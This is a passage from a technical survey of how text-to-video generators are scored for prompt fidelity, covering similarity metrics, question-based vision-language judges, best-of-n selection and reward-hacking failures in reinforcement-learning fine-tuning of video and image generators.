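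The LOVE paper's comparison across datasets appears to contain an error. For the paper's own videos, it lists LOVE's correlation of 0.747 for correspondence beside 0.095 for CLIPScore, but 0.095 is CLIPScore's correlation with perceptual quality. The figures for the other five methods compared with LOVE in that column are also for perceptual quality. The comparison also gives CLIPScore a correlation of 0.607 on FETV, where Liu and colleagues had found 0.243. A difference that large probably reflects a different calculation or different ratings, and until it is explained, the comparison's figures for other datasets are hard to rely on.

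## Judges that answer questions about the video

A vision-language judge is a generative model that takes images and text as input and writes an answer. The text can direct it to details that a CLIP or ViCLIP embedding might leave out. Using the model to score videos requires choosing what to ask it and how to turn its answer into a number.

### The probability of "yes"

The simplest approach is to ask whether the picture shows the prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the prompt into a fixed question, for example: Does this figure show "a dog chases a cat"? Please answer yes or no. Their score, VQAScore (VQA stands for visual question answering), is

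VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question containing the prompt)

Before writing each token of its answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. VQAScore is the probability of "Yes". If two pictures get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, the written answer would be "Yes" for both, but the probabilities still rank the first picture higher.

VQAScore did much better than similarity scores on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order. CLIPScore got a group score of 7.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore's results on Winoground and a similar test were two to five times those of baselines such as CLIPScore. This is a large improvement, but from a low base, and five times CLIPScore's result would be only 39%.

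Part of the gain may come from how the model combines picture and question. LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model, places the picture before the question, and each token can use only the tokens before it, so the question can't change how the model represents the picture. Lin and colleagues trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the picture and the question can influence each other's representations. CLIP-FlanT5 still uses CLIP's image encoder, but receives the picture as a series of tokens instead of a single embedding.

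Experiments described as preliminary applied VQAScore to video by averaging it over sampled frames. Like any frame average, this score doesn't depend on the order of the frames. A judge has to take several frames at once for its score to reflect their order.

### A list of small questions

A single probability also doesn't show which part of the prompt the video got wrong. *TIFA* (2023), a score for images, has a language model write multiple-choice questions about the prompt, with the correct answers. A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right.

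Splitting a prompt into separate questions can lose its meaning. Lin and colleagues give the example of one such method that, for the prompt "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", asked "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". A picture with the two people's moods swapped would pass both questions.

Guan and colleagues designed ETVA to write better questions and apply them to video. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, first lists the prompt's entities, attributes and relations. It connects every attribute and relation to an entity in a graph, then works through the graph to write yes-or-no questions. It asks about entities first, then their attributes, and asks about a relation only after covering both entities involved.

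Answering takes several steps too. The language model writes down common knowledge that the prompt takes for granted. A video-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, then describes the video without seeing the prompt, compares the description with the question and the common knowledge, and finally answers yes (1) or no (0). For n questions with answers S₁ to S_n,

ETVA = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_n) / n

For the prompt about water pouring out of a glass cup in a space station, the common knowledge is that liquids in weightlessness form floating spheres instead of falling. The answers to ETVA's eight questions are all yes for Sora's video. For Kling's video, the answers are yes to whether it contains a cup and whether it contains water, but no to whether the water is pouring out of the cup and whether it is pouring out in the space station.

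| Score | Kling's video | Sora's video, which the human rater preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| VideoScore (trained on human ratings) | 39.7 | 37.4 |
| BLIP-BLEU (compares an automatic caption with the prompt) | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| ETVA | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

Here the questions identify the right video and show what is wrong with the other one. But the result depends on an assumption about what the prompt implies. Someone who wanted a station with artificial gravity, as in many films, would get the wrong verdict.

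Another weakness is that every question counts equally. For a prompt about three owls on a branch, Sora generated four owls and still scored 88.3 (probably a misprint for 83.3, which is five questions out of six). A viewer might consider the wrong number of owls a more serious failure than one missed question in six.

Across the study's 1,575 videos, ETVA had a Spearman correlation of 0.585 with human ratings (elsewhere the paper gives 0.578 and 0.575). Its Kendall's tau of 0.472 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% for ViCLIP. It did best on shape, with a Spearman correlation of 0.751, and worst on colour, with 0.397.

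These results probably make ETVA look somewhat better than it is. The five people who rated the videos also answered ETVA's questions about them, and if the questions influenced their ratings, a score based on the same questions would have an advantage.

A question list can also include a question about the whole prompt. *DEPICT* (2026), which scores images, has a model answer each small question from the image and separately give the answer that a faithful image should show. It also uses VQAScore's probability of "yes" for the whole prompt, which could detect some relations that the small questions miss.

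### Why asking questions is not enough

Question lists did badly when the model answering them was weak. In FETV, Liu and colleagues tried Otter-VQA, which used the language model Vicuna to write the questions and the video-language model Otter to answer them. Its share of yes answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.114 with human ratings, less than half of CLIPScore's 0.243. On camera view, where CLIPScore did best, Otter-VQA's correlation was only 0.038.

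Guan and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of ETVA. In this table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer as most of the five people.

| Version of ETVA | Accuracy | Spearman's rho with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.3% | 0.585 |
| Without describing the video first | 82.7% | 0.448 |
| Without common knowledge | 67.3% | 0.355 |
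| With common knowledge but no other steps | 65.5% | 0.331 |
| Direct answers | 63.1% | 0.238 |

With direct answers, ETVA's correlation falls below ViCLIP's 0.259, even though the questions are the same and the model answering them has 72 billion parameters. The direct answers were 63.1% accurate. Averaged over the 15 generators, the complete version of ETVA answered yes to about 64% of the questions, and if people did so about as often, a judge that always answered yes would have been as accurate as the direct answers.

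The quality of the questions also affects the correlation, which fell from 0.575 to 0.429 when the language model wrote them directly from the prompt, without the graph.

Accuracy fell by 22 points without common knowledge, which is surprising because questions about colour or the number of objects would seem to need little knowledge of physics. The other steps apparently depend on it, because adding it to direct answers raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

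### A test on which CLIPScore held up

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, argued that developers had tested question-based scores too leniently, on pictures that were easy to tell apart and against weak baselines. They built 165 sets of images, each pairing one prompt with pictures that contain progressively more errors. A good score should fall as errors increase, and the researchers measured this with Spearman's rho, multiplied by 100.

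The table shows some of the results. DSG is another question-list method, and "natural mistakes" are errors that image generators made without being told to.

| Score | All images | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 |
| TIFA, with GPT-4V answering | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| DSG, with GPT-4V answering | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| DSG, with InstructBLIP answering | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| DSG, with Fuyu answering | 29.5 | 14.2 |

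On natural mistakes, CLIPScore was about as good as TIFA with GPT-4V and better than most other combinations, while using far less compute. Performance depended much more on which model answered the questions than on the choice between TIFA and DSG.

CLIPScore did even better on a second test, which measured how well a score separates groups of images with different errors. It averaged 90.7 out of 100, while the best version of TIFA reached 85.0. But this test favours scores that can take any value. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups' scores, and counts a gap in either direction. With three images per group, even random scores average about 57. A score based on a list of questions can take only a few values, so it produces ties, which lower the result.

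The ordering test is therefore the better evidence that CLIPScore was competitive, but it covers only still images, most of them from models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. It also doesn't include VQAScore, so it can't show whether the probability of "yes" has the same problem as the question lists.

### Learning from human ratings

A judge can also predict a rating directly. He, Jiang and colleagues introduced VideoScore in 2024, a multimodal language model that they fine-tuned on human ratings of generated videos. In its simplest form, this kind of training takes a video v, its prompt t and a human rating y, and adjusts the model f to reduce

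loss = average of (f(v, t) − y)²

In Guan and colleagues' comparison, a version of VideoScore built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had a correlation of 0.310 with human ratings, which was higher than ViCLIP's but about half of ETVA's.

Later judges use newer models and different kinds of feedback. GRADEO, from 2025, was trained on written critiques of videos and outputs reasons along with its scores. LOVE, the evaluator trained on 49,500 rated videos, reached 0.75 on its own test set. Much of the difference between 0.75 and VideoScore's 0.310 may come from the tests. LOVE's test videos came from the same 30 generators as its training videos, while Guan and colleagues tested VideoScore on a separate collection, which is closer to the situation of a developer judging a new generator.

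Human ratings also combine prompt fidelity with visual quality, and a model can lower its training loss by learning either one. Lin and colleagues' results on Winoground, which tests distinctions such as who does what to whom, suggest that such a model may learn what people like in a picture but little about prompt fidelity. Three image scores trained on human feedback had group scores of 4.0% (HPSv2), 6.8% (PickScore) and 12.8% (ImageReward), all below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

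Ratings of motion and event order are also scarce. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that developers therefore rely on learned evaluators that may introduce bias.

### What stronger models have changed

Recent models make much better judges, at least for simple prompts. In *FVScore*, Do, Le and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to give each video an overall rating several times and combined the ratings. They compared this judge with VBench and with their own method, FVScore, on four collections. Three are public collections with mostly simple prompts. The fourth, FVBench, has 200 complicated prompts and 400 videos by some of the strongest current generators.

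| Spearman's rho with rated text-video match | VBench | Gemini 3 Flash | FVScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCrafter | −0.150 | 0.699 | 0.728 |
| VideoFeedback | −0.079 | 0.433 | 0.564 |
| VideoFeedback2 | −0.120 | 0.629 | 0.720 |
| FVBench | 0.181 | 0.390 | 0.566 |

Otter-VQA's 0.114 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. However, Gemini's correlation is much lower on FVBench than on EvalCrafter. According to Do and colleagues, judges that give one overall rating handle exceptions, deadlines and actions that must happen whenever something else does poorly. In one example, a guard has to tap a badge to enter a corridor, but the door opens slightly before the tap. Such judges often detect that the guard goes in but miss that the events are in the wrong order.

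FVScore also uses Gemini, but it turns the prompt into a list of separate requirements. Each requirement has a tool for checking it, such as an object detector or Gemini itself, and a rule about time. The tool gives a confidence at each sampled moment, and the rule turns these confidences into a score.

For example, a glass that has to shatter might get confidences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 at four moments. The rule "eventually" takes the highest value, 0.9, so a brief event can count fully. The rule "always" takes the average, here 0.325. The rule "until" checks whether one thing holds or happens before another, as with the badge and the door.

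Stricter logic works less well. To check that something is always true, NeuS-V, an earlier method, multiplies the confidences from every moment, so a longer video scores lower even if nothing in it changes. With a confidence of 0.95 per frame, 20 frames give 0.36 and 40 frames give 0.13. When Do and colleagues replaced FVScore's rules with strict ones, its correlation on FVBench fell from 0.533 to 0.142.

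The 0.533 comes from a version without FVScore's last step, in which Gemini discards violations that people would probably not mind. It learns this from up to 40 examples taken from highly and poorly rated videos, so the complete method uses human ratings that the plain Gemini judge didn't have. Without this step, FVScore still beats plain Gemini on FVBench but scores slightly lower on EvalCrafter (0.674 against 0.699). FVScore's added complexity seems worthwhile mainly for complicated prompts.

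### Missed events and invented details

Like ViCLIP, a vision-language judge can miss what happens between the sampled frames. Sampling more frames doesn't always help. Using four times as many raised FVScore's correlation from 0.478 to 0.586 on VideoFeedback but lowered it from 0.533 to 0.310 on FVBench, because the detectors missed objects in frames blurred by fast motion and reported false violations.

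Judges can also report an object that isn't in the video, or hold the video to a requirement that isn't in the prompt. Three annotators checked FVScore's requirements and found that 96% to 97% of those taken directly from the prompt were faithful to it, compared with 83% to 89% of unstated requirements, such as physical rules that the scene implies. FVScore uses the unstated requirements to score physics and consistency, not the match with the prompt, so errors in them matter less for prompt fidelity.

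Liang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-Omni, an open model that processes video, sound and text, could judge clips generated by Sora 2 and Veo 3. In their method, Omni-Judge, the model receives instructions for the quality being judged and then rates each clip from 1 to 5.

| Spearman's rho with rated video-text match | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP | 0.091 | 0.107 |
| Omni-Judge | 0.148 | 0.079 |

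The paper concludes that Omni-Judge excels at video-text alignment, but this table doesn't support that. With 300 clips per generator, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so neither difference between Omni-Judge and ViCLIP is clear, and on Veo 3 ViCLIP has the higher correlation.

Omni-Judge gave most Sora 2 clips the top rating of 5, so it can't rank those clips against each other. Its ratings are whole numbers and averaged 4.817, so about 82% or more of the clips must have received a 5. People also rated the clips highly, which leaves little variation for any score to predict.

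Omni-Judge also did poorly on flaws such as flickering colours and freezing frames. Liang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Qwen3-Omni's training used low frame rates.

### Two judges, nearly the same ranking

In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked how much the ranking of 14 generators depends on the choice of judge. Their prompts are scripts for multi-shot videos. They measure how well a video matches its script by having Qwen3.8-27B answer yes-or-no questions about the video, which gets full credit only if each event happens in the intended shot.

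This score's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.646 on single videos and 0.855 on the ranking of generators. The second figure comes from only 14 generators, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.6 to 0.95. Both correlations are much higher than those of similarity scores in *LOVE*, but the tests differ. MSBench includes generators that often turn a multi-shot script into a single shot, which makes them easy for a judge to score low.

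Huang and colleagues then replaced Qwen with Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a model from another company. The two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.996. Part of this agreement comes from shared scores, because the second judge re-scored only four of the benchmark's 11 measures. Those four make up about 35% of the total if the benchmark's four dimensions are weighted equally, as are the measures within each, and this weighting matches the published totals.

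The rankings on the four re-scored measures had correlations of 0.75 to 0.98. Scores for single videos depended more on the judge, especially for physical plausibility, where Qwen's correlation with human ratings was only 0.305. Such a judge is therefore more reliable for comparing generators than for deciding whether a single clip is good.

MSBench also offers some evidence that question-based scores don't just reward attractive videos. Across the 14 generators, the published averages for visual appeal and for the questions have a Spearman correlation of about −0.14. In LOVE, human ratings of quality and prompt fidelity had a correlation of 0.90 across generators. The difference is partly because MSBench requires several shots, and a beautiful single-shot video doesn't meet that requirement.

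### Cost and changing versions

Question lists take far more compute than similarity scores. ETVA's larger benchmark has 2,000 prompts and about 12,000 questions, so testing ten generators on it takes about 120,000 answers, and a 72-billion-parameter model needs several steps for each one. At the speed Hessel and colleagues measured, CLIP would take about 40 minutes to process eight frames from each of the resulting 20,000 videos. VQAScore and VideoScore take less compute than ETVA because they don't need a separate answer for every detail.

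Scores also depend on the judge's version. Anyone can still download the CLIP model behind a score from 2021 and get the same result for the same frames. But the company behind a closed judge can change or withdraw it, and then new generators' scores can't be compared with older ones unless someone runs the new judge on the old videos. In Saxon and colleagues' ordering test, DSG's result ranged from 29.5 to 79.6 depending only on which model answered the questions. A published score from a vision-language judge therefore needs to include the exact model version, the questions and the frame rate.

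## Similarity as a target for selection and training

When developers use a similarity score to filter training clips, choose among outputs or train a generator, they favor videos with unusually high scores. These videos may differ a lot from the ordinary ones on which researchers measured the score's agreement with human judgments.

### Filtering the training clips

Web video captions often describe the clip badly, and a model trained on them would learn wrong links between words and pictures. A common filter samples eight evenly spaced frames from each clip, averages their CLIP similarity to the caption, and discards the clip if the average is below a threshold. Developers usually add filters for blur, watermarks and lack of motion, and raise the thresholds in later stages of training.

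The benefit of filtering clips by score depends on how well the score tracks the true match between clip and caption. Suppose the score and the true match are both normally distributed over the clips, with a correlation of r. Keeping the top 30% by score, as InternVid's filter did, raises the average score by 1.16 standard deviations and the average match by r × 1.16 standard deviations, which is 0.35 if r is 0.3.

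The filter compares clips that have different captions, so caption wording affects which clips it keeps. If CLIP tends to give higher cosines to captions that name one plain object, the filter will keep too many clips with such captions. It also can't favour captions that get the order of events right, because it averages over frames. But most of these clips are camera footage that nobody made to score well with CLIP, so while filtering can bias the data, it is unlikely to fill it with videos that score well because of CLIP's errors.

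### Choosing the best of several videos

A developer can also make n clips for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This works even with a closed model, but it costs n times as much.

Let S be a clip's score and F its true fidelity, both measured in standard deviations from the generator's average for that prompt. If S and F are jointly normal with correlation r, then

F = r × S + √(1 − r²) × e

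where e is random noise, independent of S, with an average of zero. Picking the clip with the highest S doesn't favour any particular e, so e still averages zero in the chosen clip. This leaves

expected gain in F = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal numbers.

| Clips per prompt (n) | m(n) | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
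| 9 | 1.49 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The gain is proportional to r but grows slowly with n. Three clips and a score with r = 0.6 give a larger gain than nine clips and a score with r = 0.3.

The r in this formula is the correlation among clips that one generator makes for one prompt. The correlations in LOVE and ETVA pool different prompts and generators, so they can't directly replace r.

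### Reranking with CLIPScore and VQAScore

The best measurements come from still images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a study by the team behind VQAScore, used the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL to make nine images each for 800 prompts. Three people rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. Without selection, the average rating was 4.03 for DALL-E 3 and 3.30 for SD-XL.

The table shows how much the average rating changed when each score was used to pick one image out of nine. The last row shows the change when human ratings were used, for which r is 1. Dividing a score's gain by the gain in that row cancels m(9) and gives the r implied by the formula.

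| Image chosen by | DALL-E 3: gain | DALL-E 3: implied r | SD-XL: gain | SD-XL: implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| PickScore (CLIP fine-tuned on human choices) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| VQAScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Human ratings | 0.58 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Each gain has a statistical uncertainty of roughly 0.015, so CLIPScore had no clear effect on DALL-E 3's images. The true correlations are probably a little higher than the implied ones because the human ratings are noisy.

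The formula also predicts that choosing from nine images instead of three multiplies the gain by about 1.8. VQAScore's results were reasonably close, with the gain growing from 0.13 to 0.22 on DALL-E 3 and from 0.13 to 0.26 on SD-XL. Its lead over CLIPScore was largest on prompts involving counting, comparison or negation, where choosing by VQAScore raised DALL-E 3's rating by 0.28 and choosing by CLIPScore lowered it by 0.04.

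Not every question-based score does this well. *What You See is What You Read* (2023) found that VQ², which generates questions and answers about an image, chose better images than CLIP on two sets of prompts. In *GenAI-Bench*, however, VQ² gained no more than CLIPScore on SD-XL and only 0.05 more on DALL-E 3.

None of these results covers video, where the chosen clip must also show the right motion. When Wu and colleagues used CLIP to choose one of 32 GODIVA clips, the human rating rose by only about three points out of 100.

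### The usual training objective

Selection leaves the generator as it was. Training makes high-scoring videos more likely, and the usual objective to maximise is

J(θ) = E[R(x, c)] − β × KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here c is a prompt, x is a video generated for it, and R(x, c) is the reward, for example a similarity score. The generator has weights θ and produces videos with distribution p_θ, and p_ref is the original model's distribution. E is the average over prompts and over videos from p_θ.

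KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_θ / p_ref) over the new model's videos. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model makes more videos that the original rarely would. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, give the best possible solution to this trade-off:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

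Suppose the original model makes two clips equally often, and their rewards are 0.30 and 0.28. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, the first becomes exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely as the second. With a β of 0.1, it becomes only 1.2 times as likely. With no penalty, the best solution is to make only the highest-scoring clip for each prompt. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links this tendency to the loss of variety in visual generators.

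As with selection, the gain in fidelity depends on the correlation r. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the same normality assumption holds, training to the optimum raises the average reward by 1/β and the average fidelity by r/β. Under these assumptions, optimising harder would always help.

### Gradients through the scorer

If the scorer's gradient is available, training can use it directly. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) does this with VADER, a method that scores each generated clip with a reward model and backpropagates the gradient to the generator's weights.

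For prompt fidelity, the reward adds up the similarity between the prompt and each frame:

R(x, c) = g(frame 1, c) + g(frame 2, c) + … + g(frame N, c)

In the experiments, g was HPSv2 or PickScore. With a fixed number of frames, this sum favours still clips just as the frame average does. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their frames could become identical, but report that this didn't happen. They think the generator's original training prevented it.

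VADER's objective has no KL penalty. To avoid over-optimisation, VADER backpropagates the gradient through only the last few denoising steps, and through just one in the experiments. This also saves memory, as does scoring a random subset of the frames. Training took about 12 hours on two graphics cards.

They also tried a reward that uses the whole clip. VideoMAE, a video model fine-tuned to recognise actions, gave the probability that the clip showed the action named in the prompt. A whole-clip reward can respond to motion and allow individual frames to differ from the prompt, but this one covers only a fixed list of actions.

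### Rewards without gradients

Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself, so it also works with a closed vision-language judge. The generator makes a group of clips for one prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, each clip's advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four clips with CLIP scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26 have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.019. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Scores of 0.2902, 0.2901, 0.2900 and 0.2897 would give the same advantages. Wang and colleagues warn that this division can magnify negligible differences, which is a particular risk with CLIP because its scores are so close together. Ye and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

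A single score for a whole clip provides little information for training. A reward gradient provides more because it gives the direction in which to change each colour value, and a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels has 3.1 million of them. After 100 training steps, VADER, which uses reward gradients, had reached a higher reward than DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and its lead grew with resolution. This shows that VADER optimises the reward faster, but it does not show that its videos are better, because reward hacking also raises the reward.

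Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of computation. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this type of generator, took 19 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary fine-tuning. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 to 32 data-centre graphics cards for applying DanceGRPO (2025) to the video model HunyuanVideo.

### Why strong optimisation breaks the formula

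The assumption of normality describes ordinary outputs. Suppose it fails for one clip in 10,000, which scores 5 standard deviations above average but has fidelity 3 standard deviations below average. For all other clips, score and fidelity correlate at r = 0.6.

| Clips per prompt | Chance that the bad clip wins | Average score of the chosen clip | Average fidelity of the chosen clip |
|---|---|---|---|
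| 9 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.4 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.6 | −1.05 |

When selection or training targets the similarity score, the score keeps rising while fidelity stalls and then collapses. A comparison with human ratings would probably not have revealed this problem, because a sample of 500 clips has only a 5% chance of including a clip with a high score and low fidelity. Even in a very large sample, such clips would lower the correlation between scores and ratings by less than 0.01.

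Training can have a similar effect to picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 clips per prompt, which nobody does in practice. Each update builds on the gains of the previous one, so after a few hundred updates the generator may mostly make videos that the original would almost never have made. Training with the score's gradient gets there even faster, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the score.

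### The reward rises and the motion stops

Su and colleagues measured this on the small version of Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model. Their reward came from a model trained on pairs of better and worse videos, not from a similarity score. This reward model scores clips in compressed form, before the generator has finished removing the noise. They then froze it and trained the generator to raise the reward, while also training the generator on real videos as an anchor.

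| Training step | Reward | Videos with motion (VBench) | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The test appears to use 72 videos, so the number with motion fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because a person who doesn't move is easy to keep the same. The loss of motion would lower a VBench total by only about 2.5 points out of 100.

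Reward hacking doesn't always stop motion. In another run with a frozen reward model, motion stayed about the same, but imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0 within 500 steps. VBench's aesthetic score rose from 60.3 to 64.2 in that run, so someone who checked only that score would have seen an improvement.

Fine-tuning without a reward can also reduce motion, so a loss of motion doesn't prove reward hacking. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video model, on real clips without a reward, the share of videos with motion fell from 67% to 33%. The anchor in Su and colleagues' experiment is the same kind of training, so it may have contributed to the still videos. However, a variant with the same anchor but a different reward target kept its motion, though in a much shorter training run.

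A reward model that correlates more strongly with quality seems to postpone the collapse. Su and colleagues built four reward models from different layers of the generator, whose rewards correlated with VBench's imaging quality at 0.37 to 0.54. Motion collapsed after 290 updates with the lowest-correlation model and after 850 with the highest. The two models in between followed the same order.

Direct evidence on CLIP as the reward comes from image generation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained on CLIP similarity alone and evaluated with HPS and HP, two models that predict human preferences.

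| Change from the original model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The average CLIP score started at 0.29, so it rose by only about 0.02 in total. Another score, ICT, rose by 6.16%. The generator may therefore have followed its prompts better while its images became less attractive.

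These studies measured the damage with automatic scores, so they don't show how much of it people would notice.

### Penalties and early stopping

Penalties slow reward hacking, but they also slow useful training. Without the anchor on real videos, Su and colleagues' generator made blurred clips after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. With the anchor, one run showed no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. Ye and colleagues found a similar trade-off with β. A smaller value raised the reward faster but led to more hacking.

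Early stopping looks better in the CLIP experiment, where stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half of the final gain in CLIP score and lost less than 0.1% on HPS and HP. But the CLIP score was still rising then, so a developer would need another measure to decide when to stop. If the developer uses VBench for this, it is no longer an independent test of the result.

### Several rewards at once

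Developers often train on a weighted sum of rewards, hoping that each will measure flaws the others don't. But the sum can rise while one reward falls. If CLIP similarity rises by 0.10, a motion score falls by 0.04 and both have equal weight, the change counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues note in their survey that goals for video, such as stability and expressiveness, can conflict.

Ba and colleagues attribute the harm to using one target for all prompts, because the highest reward a good image can reach varies by prompt. The constant target in their formula doesn't affect the gradient, so the harm must come from continuing to optimize the reward after better images can no longer raise it.

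Their remedy is to generate many images for each prompt and use as targets those that no other image matches or beats on every reward. They report that people preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons. But only 17.1% of images improved on all four rewards at once, and the method hasn't been shown to work for video.

### Rewarding motion

A generator can also exploit a motion reward added to prevent still videos. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion with a reward model meant to distinguish real from generated movement between neighbouring frames. The full method also rewards longer movements, updates the reward models during training, and makes the anchor on real videos more effective.

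| Version | Appearance (VBench) | Motion (VBench) | Amount of motion | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 396 |
| Short-term motion reward | 81.62 | 91.01 | 4.29 | 503 |
| Full method | 83.63 | 86.98 | 4.35 | 402 |

With the first reward alone, VBench's motion score rose by five points, but the amount of motion fell slightly and everything else got worse. The full method avoided most of these declines but kept only about one point of the gain. FVD mostly reflects single frames, so it is stronger evidence for the appearance result than for the motion result.

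### Updating the reward model

A reward model becomes unreliable when the generator makes videos unlike those in the reward model's training data. Retraining it on the generator's latest videos should help. When Ye and colleagues added this retraining to a version with both motion rewards, the appearance score rose from 82.5 to 83.6 and FVD improved from 460 to 402.

Su and colleagues found that updating the reward model was not enough on its own. In one run with updates, the share of videos with motion rose to 89.7% and then fell to 19.4%. Wang and colleagues describe a general risk that the generator and reward model converge on the same shortcuts unless outside data, such as human preferences, corrects them.

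Changing the target reward worked better. The earlier runs trained the generator towards a reward of 0.9 for every video, which it never reached, so the reward kept driving changes throughout training. Su and colleagues instead set the target to the reward of a real video for the same prompt. The reward stops driving changes once a generated video scores as high as the real one, and this happened on 44% of the steps. Motion stayed at 69.4%, and imaging quality fell by about two points.

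Their full method, CoRe, also pulls the generated videos' features towards those of the real ones. They report that 86.7% of this version's videos have motion and that it averages 84.1 over six VBench measures, compared with 81.4 for the original model. The appendix is supposed to list every run, but none of its runs has these figures. Its two runs of this kind average 81.0 and 81.4. Both have more motion than the original model, but their imaging quality is about six points lower.

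CoRe's published VBench total of 84.92, the highest in the comparison, does not match its component scores. With a quality score of 85.40 and a semantic score of 82.20, VBench's formula gives 84.76, slightly below the 84.78 of SIPO, a rival method trained on preference pairs. CoRe's semantic score did rise by 2.1 points, which is a better sign of prompt fidelity than the total.

### One encoder in four roles

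A developer can use CLIP to filter the training clips, encode the generator's prompts, compute the reward, and evaluate the result. An error that CLIP makes in all four roles is then very hard to notice.

The filter may keep a clip of a dog chasing a cat that is captioned "a cat chases a dog". CLIP's text encoder gives the generator nearly the same embedding for that caption as for "a dog chases a cat", which gives the generator little help in distinguishing the two prompts. If the prompt is "a dog chases a cat" and the generated video shows a cat chasing a dog, the reward and the final score barely fall.

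Replacing CLIP as a generator's text encoder does not fix the problems with using CLIP as a reward. *GenAI-Bench* found that image generators with text encoders from language models followed prompts better than those with CLIP's text encoder, although the generators differed in other ways too. A generator with a better text encoder can represent who chases whom, but a CLIP reward is still only slightly higher when the video gets this right.

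The best-of-n formula shows how misleading a judge can be when it is related to the score used for selection. If a developer uses one score to choose the best of nine clips, a second score that has a correlation of q with the first rises by q × 1.49 standard deviations. Suppose both scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true fidelity. Fidelity then rises by 0.89 standard deviations. If the scores' errors are independent, q is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the second score rises by 0.53. Dividing that rise by the second score's correlation with fidelity, 0.6, gives the true gain of 0.89.

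If both scores come from the same encoder, q might be 0.9. The second score then rises by 1.34, and the same division gives an apparent gain of 2.2, about two and a half times the real one. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so if a generator is trained on one of them, the other will overstate its gain to some degree, and so will CLIPScore.

In CoRe, the reward model shares layers with the generator, so every update to the generator changes the features the reward model uses to compute its score, even while the reward model's own weights stay fixed.

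## Similarity as a target in adversarial robustness tests

In an adversarial test, researchers look for small changes to a prompt that make a generator fail badly. If a harmless rewording makes a cyclist disappear from a street scene, users can't rely on the generator, however well it does on a benchmark's standard prompts. Researchers try many versions of a prompt to find such a change. Having people watch all the resulting videos would take too long, so they use a similarity score to measure how well each video matches the original prompt. They then keep the video with the lowest score, the reverse of best-of-n selection.

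The main example for video comes from Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, a paper from December 2025 that they later revised. They state the goal as

minimise f(G(X′)) while g(X, X′) > ε

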